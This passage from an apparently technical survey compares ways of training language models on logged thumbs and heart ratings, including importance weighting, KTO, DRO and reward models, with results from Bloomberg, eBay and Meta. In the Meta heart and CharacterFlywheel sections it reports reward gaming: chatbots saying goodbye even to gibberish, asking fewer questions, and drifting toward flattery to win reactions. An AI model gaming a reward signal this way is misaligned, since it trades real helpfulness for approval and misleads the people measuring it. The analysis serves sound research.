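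Neither loss contains the logging policy's probabilities. This does no harm at the first step if π_ref wrote the logged answers, because every importance weight is then 1. But suppose π_ref gives answers A and B equal probability, while the system that collected the ratings showed A nine times as often as B. If 60% of A's ratings and 80% of B's are positive, KTO's net push is 0.9 · (0.6 - 0.4) = 0.18 towards A and 0.1 · (0.8 - 0.2) = 0.06 towards B, so training favours A, the worse answer.

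A third approach treats the rating as part of the prompt. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a model to reproduce each logged answer given the question and the feedback that answer received, then prompt the model for an answer that gets positive feedback. This also works with written comments such as "correct but too long". By Bayes' rule, the model learns to give each answer a probability proportional to π0(y|x) times its chance of positive feedback. If the old system showed A and B equally often, the new one shows B 57% of the time, and the share of users who like their answer rises only slightly, from 70% to 71.4%. Luo and colleagues then add a second stage, in which the model writes new answers and gets new feedback.

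Only some of these methods are importance-weighted risk minimization:

| Method | Uses the logging policy's probabilities | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Capped whole-answer weights | Yes | Importance-weighted risk minimization |
| Token-level or length-normalized weights | Yes | A rough approximation of it |
| Choice of prompt, model or candidate | Yes | Importance-weighted risk minimization |
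| DRO | No | Regression |
| KTO | No | Raising and lowering labelled answers up to a limit |
| BCO | No | Classification |
| Feedback in the prompt | No | Imitation |

In a borderline case, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a language model on fixed answers with rewards of +1 and -1, using clipped token ratios that look like importance weights. But the ratios compare the new model with the reference model, and the answers came from public datasets, so the ratios don't correct for how likely the original source was to produce each answer.

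KTO and DRO date from 2024. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes later methods, including A\*PO, which also uses regression without a reward model, and RLBFF, which replaces a vague good-or-bad label with a yes-or-no judgment on a specific criterion such as correctness.

### Evidence from small choices

The closest test of CRM itself on thumbs ratings is the Bloomberg pilot that Swaminathan and Joachims reported in 2015. To answer a query, Bloomberg's system used a search function to collect candidate answers and a classifier to pick the best one or decline to answer. To make the log usable, Bloomberg had the classifier choose at random, giving higher-scoring candidates higher probabilities. It treated "no answer" as one more candidate and adjusted the randomness so that the system declined about as often as before.

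Swaminathan and Joachims used POEM to train a policy on about 4,000 logged choices with thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, which produced the estimated gain of more than 30% mentioned earlier. The same training without the variance penalty gave an estimated loss of 3.5%. Neither policy was deployed. If half of the ratings were positive, the standard error from the 500 or so test ratings would be about 4.5% of that share even if every importance weight were 1, so the 3.5% loss could easily be chance. The 30% gain is less likely to be chance, but the large weights that a changed policy brings would widen its margin of error too.

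For prompts, the evidence comes from simulation. Kiyohara and colleagues used a policy to choose one of 1,000 single-word prompts for each user, and a fixed language model then described films using the chosen prompt. The rewards came from a model trained on the MovieLens film ratings. With 50,000 log entries, their method's improvement over descriptions written without a prompt was about five times the average improvement from the other methods, which included ordinary importance weighting, a reward model and a doubly robust estimate. In a simpler simulation with 1,000 actions, it did better with 500 entries than the others did with 8,000. Because a known model generated the film feedback from the text, the film experiment shows that the method can find a signal, but it doesn't show that real clicks contain one.

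### Evidence from parses and translations

Before chatbots were common, researchers in machine translation and *semantic parsing*, which turns a question into a database query, tried to learn from logged feedback on whole sequences. Their systems always gave the most likely output, so importance weights could not correct the bias in the logs.

Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, argued that such logs still contain some exploration, because the same word or phrase gets different translations in different sentences. On the German talks described earlier, logs that held only the most likely translations gave gains of 0.67 BLEU points with a self-normalized objective and 2.02 with a reward model added, almost the same as randomized logs. This supports learning from deterministic logs, but the larger gain again depended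 on the reward model.

The gains were smaller with real people. Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, recruited nine people to judge about 1,000 queries to the OpenStreetMap database. Most people can't read such queries, so the interface broke each one into plain statements about details such as the town and the kind of place, and people marked each statement right or wrong. A judgment took 16 seconds on average. These marks gave feedback on individual tokens, so the parser could learn from the correct parts of a wrong query.

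| Training | F1 score, human feedback | F1 score, simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parser | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Imitating the fully correct queries | 57.79 | 63.22 |
| Whole-query feedback | 58.04 | 61.80 |
| Token-level feedback | 58.11 | 63.85 |
| Token-level feedback, normalized | 58.44 | 64.41 |

The simulated log had 22,765 entries, and most of the gain there came from imitating the correct queries. The normalization in the last row was an early attempt to solve the minibatch problem that BanditNet addresses. It divides by the parser's average probability for the logged queries, which Lawrence and Riezler recalculated about four times per pass through the log. Because that average stays fixed during each update, dividing by it only rescales the step and can't reproduce the full effect of self-normalization, which comes from how the average changes with the policy.

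The largest of these tests on real user ratings failed. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used 148,000 star ratings that eBay customers had left on the Spanish translations of 69,412 product titles. Half of the titles had five stars. Three bilingual experts rated a sample of 1,000 titles, and their ratings did not correlate with the customers' (-0.05), though the experts hardly agreed with one another either. Customers may have been rating the product, the picture or the purchase rather than the translation.

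| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Starting system | 28.38 |
| Learning from the ratings | 28.19 |
| Learning from shuffled ratings | 28.19 |
| Learning from the ratings plus a reward model | 28.41 |
| Imitating all logged translations | 34.47 |
| Imitating only those with five stars | 34.35 |
| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.16 |

Imitating the logged translations helped a great deal, because they came from eBay's production system and the starting system had never seen product titles. Selecting translations by their real star ratings did not work significantly better than using random ratings.

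Clicks were more useful. Customers have a reason to click on the title of the product they want, but no reason to rate its grammar. When a customer typed a Spanish query and then clicked on a translated title, Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded the words in the title that matched the query. BLEU hardly changed, at 34.52, but the share of title words that matched the query rose from 63% with imitation alone to 68%.

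### Evidence from whole answers

For general-purpose language models, the main tests of learning from single labelled answers have used labels from sources other than logged ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues took public collections of human comparisons between two answers, then labelled the preferred answer good and the other bad. On models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat *direct preference optimization* (DPO), the standard method that learns from the comparisons themselves. KTO still matched DPO after they removed up to 90% of the good examples, which is encouraging for logs where one kind of rating is rare. Their simpler method, with rewards of +1 and -1, also matched DPO on all but the largest model, but it was sensitive to its settings.

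Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with KTO on UltraFeedback, a collection of answers scored by GPT-4, and used another language model as the judge. DRO won 63.4% of the comparisons with a 770-million-parameter model and 57.5% with a 3-billion-parameter model. They converted the scores to good and bad labels for KTO, so DRO had more information to learn from. Both models are very small by current standards, and DRO's lead was narrower with the larger one.

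None of these whole-answer tests used ratings from a chatbot's own users. Labels from comparisons or from GPT-4 cover every answer in the dataset and come from judges whose task is to assess the answer, whereas users choose what to rate. The eBay ratings had neither advantage. Anyone who trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can run Kreutzer and colleagues' simple check, which is to train another model on randomly shuffled ratings. If that model does just as well, the improvement came from the logged answers and not from users' opinions of them.

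## When is a reward model the better use of the same ratings?

A reward model makes most sense when the actions are long written answers and the developer can keep collecting ratings as the policy changes. It can score answers that nobody has rated, so training can use answers outside the log. But the scores are predictions, and training tends to push the policy toward answers that the reward model scores too high.

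### Scoring fresh answers

The usual route is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) still calls the dominant way to fit language models to human preferences. It starts from a model that has learned to imitate good examples. With thumbs ratings, the steps are:

1. Fit a reward model r̂(x,y) that predicts the chance of a thumbs-up.
2. Let the language model in training write new answers to a batch of questions.
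3. Score the answers with the reward model and subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model.
4. Make answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely, then return to step 2.

The most common algorithms for the last step are GRPO and *proximal policy optimization* (PPO).

Most reward models learn from comparisons between two answers to the same question. Han and colleagues tested whether ratings of single answers would be enough. They took a public set of comparisons, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good if it had won and bad if it had lost. A reward model trained on these labels was 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples.

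Since the current policy writes the answers, training needs no large whole-answer weights, however long the answers are. Importance weights come back when we ask how much the reward model's errors matter. Over the new policy's answers, the average error equals

average over the log of w(x,y) · (r̂(x,y) - r(x,y))

which is the error that a doubly robust estimate corrects. Its size is at most the square root of the mean squared weight times the reward model's mean squared error on the log. A reward model can therefore be very accurate on logged answers and badly wrong about a policy that has moved away from them.

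Suppose 1% of logged answers end with a warm goodbye, and the reward model scores these 0.2 too high and the rest correctly. Its average error on the log is only 0.002, which is easy to miss, but it overrates a policy that always says goodbye by 0.2. How far training moves toward that policy depends on the weight β of the KL penalty. If goodbyes make no real difference to users, the policy with the best penalized score uses them in 7% of answers at β = 0.1, in 36% at β = 0.05 and in more than 99% at β = 0.02.

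### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues built a reward model for Meta's chatbot from the hearts that users leave on about one message in a thousand. They trained a small language model on a million answers, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict which ones had a heart. Given one answer with a heart and one without, the model scored the first higher 85% of the time. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so they expected it to improve only the chatbot's tone and style.

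They first used the heart model to predict live results. For ten chatbot versions, none trained directly on hearts, they compared the heart model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts with the change in hearts in live tests. The correlation was 0.95.

They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three reward models at once. One scored helpfulness and one scored safety, both based on paid annotators' comparisons, and the third was the heart model. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the best one. A run took one to two days on 256 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Three otherwise identical versions gave the heart model different weights, and each then answered about a million prompts from randomly assigned users:

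| | No weight | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Change in hearts, live | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A million prompts yield only about a thousand hearts. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and the interval for the larger one runs from 18.7% to 37.4%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though the same user may send many.

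The goodbyes are a clear case of gaming the signal. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in reply to every message, even when the user typed only gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The extra goodbyes can't explain much of the 28%, because at twice the usual rate of hearts, another 2% of messages with "bye" would add only about 2% more hearts. Most of the gain probably came from a more cheerful tone, and it was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

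The experiment shows that a reward model fitted to sparse reactions can change what real users do, but not that the answers got better. The live test measured the same hearts that training had optimized for, and the helpfulness score fell by 16% at the highest weight. Han and colleagues preferred the version with a weight of 0.1 and suggested that a later version could be optimized for hearts only where the helpfulness score is already high.

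### A reward model that stopped tracking users

Meta had a similar problem with its character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions. The main reward models learned from annotators' comparisons, and smaller models predicted user reactions such as a thumbs-up.

In a live test of version 12, use per active user fell by 2.9%, and the share of users who were active hardly changed. Yet a reward model fitted to user traffic had rated its answers above the previous version's in 70.7% of cases, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. A second reward model, fitted to internal conversations, had rated the new answers higher only 43.7% of the time. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats a large gap between the two models' win rates as a warning.

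Reward models also go out of date. A model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 picked the preferred answer 72.5% of the time on September's data but 57% of the time on October's. When annotators chatted with the system themselves instead of judging stored conversations, its accuracy fell from 61% to 50%, which is no better than chance. Retraining with the new comparisons restored most of the accuracy each time.

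Nie and colleagues concluded that models of user reactions, including thumbs-up, were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often skipped the button after a clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer, so the thumbs-up model scored long answers above questions. They also pressed it at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. Some kinds of conversation get far more positive reactions than others, so the model could score well by identifying the kind of conversation, regardless of the answer's quality.

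Instead, the team uses the thumbs model as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers, then trains the chatbot to imitate the top-ranked ones. This limits how far a faulty score can move the policy, because picking the best of k answers makes no answer more than k times as likely as before. Repeated rounds can still add up to a large change.

### Allowing for users who don't react

A heart model also confuses liking an answer with being inclined to react to it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to separate the two. In their setting, a reaction such as copying an answer appears only if the user is satisfied and also acts:

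chance of a reaction = chance of satisfaction × chance that a satisfied user reacts

They train one network for each factor and use both to estimate how likely each silent user was to be satisfied. They tested this on public datasets with complete labels, after hiding most of the positive ones. On UltraFeedback, their method explained 52% of the variance in the true labels, compared with 15% for both a reward model trained with silence counted as dislike and one corrected with inverse propensities. In a separate test on safety data, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each reward model, and its safety score on a standard benchmark was 0.93 with their method and 0.84 when silence counted as dislike.

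As with thumbs ratings, the log alone can't separate how often users are satisfied from how often satisfied users react. Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased, but only if the estimated split between the two is correct. In the tests where they varied the reaction rate, at least 10% of satisfied users reacted. For Meta's chatbot, the figure would be 0.2% if half of all answers satisfied their users.

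### Reweighting the reward model's data

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies importance weighting to reward-model training. A reward model that can't represent the true rewards fits best where it has the most data, as the straight line in the earlier example did. Those data come from the starting policy, so the fit gets worse on the answers the policy writes as training changes it, and more labels on the starting policy's answers don't help.

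Their remedy is to pause training, reweight the old labels to match the current policy, and fit the reward model again. Each of their labels compares two answers, y₁ and y₂, so its weight is

w = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x) / (π0(y₁|x) · π0(y₂|x))

For a single thumbs rating, the weight would be the usual ratio for one answer. The method needs no new labels, but it needs the old policy's probability for every labelled answer. With exact weights and enough data, the refitted model approaches the best available fit for the current policy. But the error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so long answers cause the same problem as in IPS.

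In practice, Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights drastically by capping each one at about 10 and then raising it to the power 0.001. If every token in two 106-token answers has become half as likely, the exact weight is about 10⁻⁶⁴, but the weight used in training is 0.86. Because of the cap, no pair gets a weight above 1.003.

They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using a language model with a billion parameters. A larger reward model stood in for people, both to label the training data and to judge the results. The win rates are against reference summaries:

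| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, with part of its training state reset | 60.0% |
| PPO, with the KL penalty measured from a more recent policy | 67.5% |
| Corrected reward model, two stages | 68.6% |
| Corrected reward model, three stages | 71.7% |

The full method gains 12 percentage points, but about two thirds of that comes from moving the reference point of the KL penalty, which requires no weights. The estimate of the remaining four points is based on a single run of each method. Over three runs, PPO averaged 62.9% and the three-stage method 73.6%, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.7 points. The comparison also lacks a version that refits the reward model with equal weights, so we can't tell how much the weighting contributes. The full method works well and adds only 19% to the running time. With GPT-4.1 nano as labeller and judge, it raised the win rate from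 57.0% to 70.4%.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) keeps the reward model current in a different way, by training it on the policy's new answers during reinforcement learning. No new human ratings are collected for these answers.

### Direct training against a reward model

Ideally, someone would train one model directly on a chatbot's thumbs ratings and another through a reward model fitted to the same ratings, then let users judge both. The available comparisons fall short of this. The most informative is again by Ackermann and colleagues, who gave the direct method DPO and the reward-model route the same labelled pairs, about 278,000 of them. The table shows win rates against reference answers:

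| Task and model | DPO | Reward model | Corrected reward model, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The ordinary reward-model method did better in three of the six comparisons and worse in the other three. Every row except the first comes from a single run, and the 6.9-billion-parameter policy had to be trained with a reward model of only one billion parameters. Ackermann and colleagues found that DPO did better than the reward-model method with fewer labels and worse with more.

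Direct training takes much less computing time. On eight A100 chips, fitting the reward model for the smallest policy took 42 minutes and the reinforcement learning took 507, mostly because the policy had to generate new answers. DPO skips the reinforcement learning. Its results got worse when it was trained on more than about 100,000 examples, so extra computing time would not have helped it.

*Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) found that direct training with KTO did far better than PPO with a reward model on tool calling, where a model writes commands for other software. The reward model had been highly accurate in evaluation, but it gave a high score to an answer with formatting errors and irrelevant code. However, the examples were not user ratings, and a tool call is either right or wrong, which is seldom true of a chat answer.

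Accuracy on held-out labels is a poor guide to how useful a reward model will be. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that, in 12 simulated control tasks, some reward models predicted preferences markedly better than others, but all led to policies of similar quality.

### Combining the two

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the doubly robust estimate to comparisons. A preference model predicts how often people would prefer the new policy's answers, and a weighted term corrects that model's errors on the logged pairs.

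The correction still contains whole-answer weights, so it helps less as answers get longer. In the earlier example with six million ratings, even a perfect reward model only lowers the standard error from 0.004 to 0.002 for 500-token answers. For 2,000-token answers, the standard error falls from 6.6 to 4.2, which is still too large to be useful.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes *UNA*, which uses no importance weights. It trains the policy by regression, as DRO does, and the target can be either a user's rating or a reward model's score.

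The log can also be used to check a new model before release. Bhargava and Jain (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, use rankings of an older model's answers to estimate how people would rank a new model's answers, with either a reward model or importance weights. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, warn that human feedback is harder to estimate than ordinary rewards because it is sparse and depends on several underlying factors.

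For a heavily retrained model, the weights are usually too large for this check. It works much better if the new system simply lets the old model write k answers and shows the one with the highest score. Let F be the share of the old model's answers to a question that score below the logged answer. If there are no ties, the logged answer's importance weight is

w = k · F^(k-1)

We can estimate F by having the old model answer the question again a few dozen times. The length of the answer doesn't matter, and no weight exceeds k. With k = 4, the mean squared weight is 16/7, or about 2.3, so 10,000 held-out ratings let us estimate the share of satisfied users with a standard error of about 0.01 if that share is 60%. If the reward model overrates certain answers, this estimate will show it, because it uses users' ratings of those answers.

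The check must use ratings that were not used to train the reward model. These ratings still come only from users who chose to rate, so the check can't detect when a policy is only better at getting satisfied users to rate.

### Choosing a route

Direct training here includes both importance-weighted methods and methods without weights, such as DRO and KTO.

| Condition | Favours direct training | Favours a reward model |
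|---|---|---|
| Number of possible actions | A few prompts, models or candidate answers, where weights stay small | Free-form answers, where weights explode |
| Recorded propensities | Exact, so weighted estimates are unbiased | Missing or unreliable, though DRO and KTO don't need them either |
| Coverage | The old system often took the actions that the new policy would take | The new answers are absent from the log but resemble rated ones |
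| Amount of data | Few labels for whole answers, or many ratings of each option in a small set | Many labels on varied answers, and enough computing power to generate new ones |
| Trust in the reward model | It fails on the new policy's answers, or mostly recognizes the type of conversation | Its scores agree with new ratings of the new policy's answers |
| Ability to collect new ratings | None, so nobody could catch the reward model's errors | Regular ratings of the current policy, with a live test before each release |
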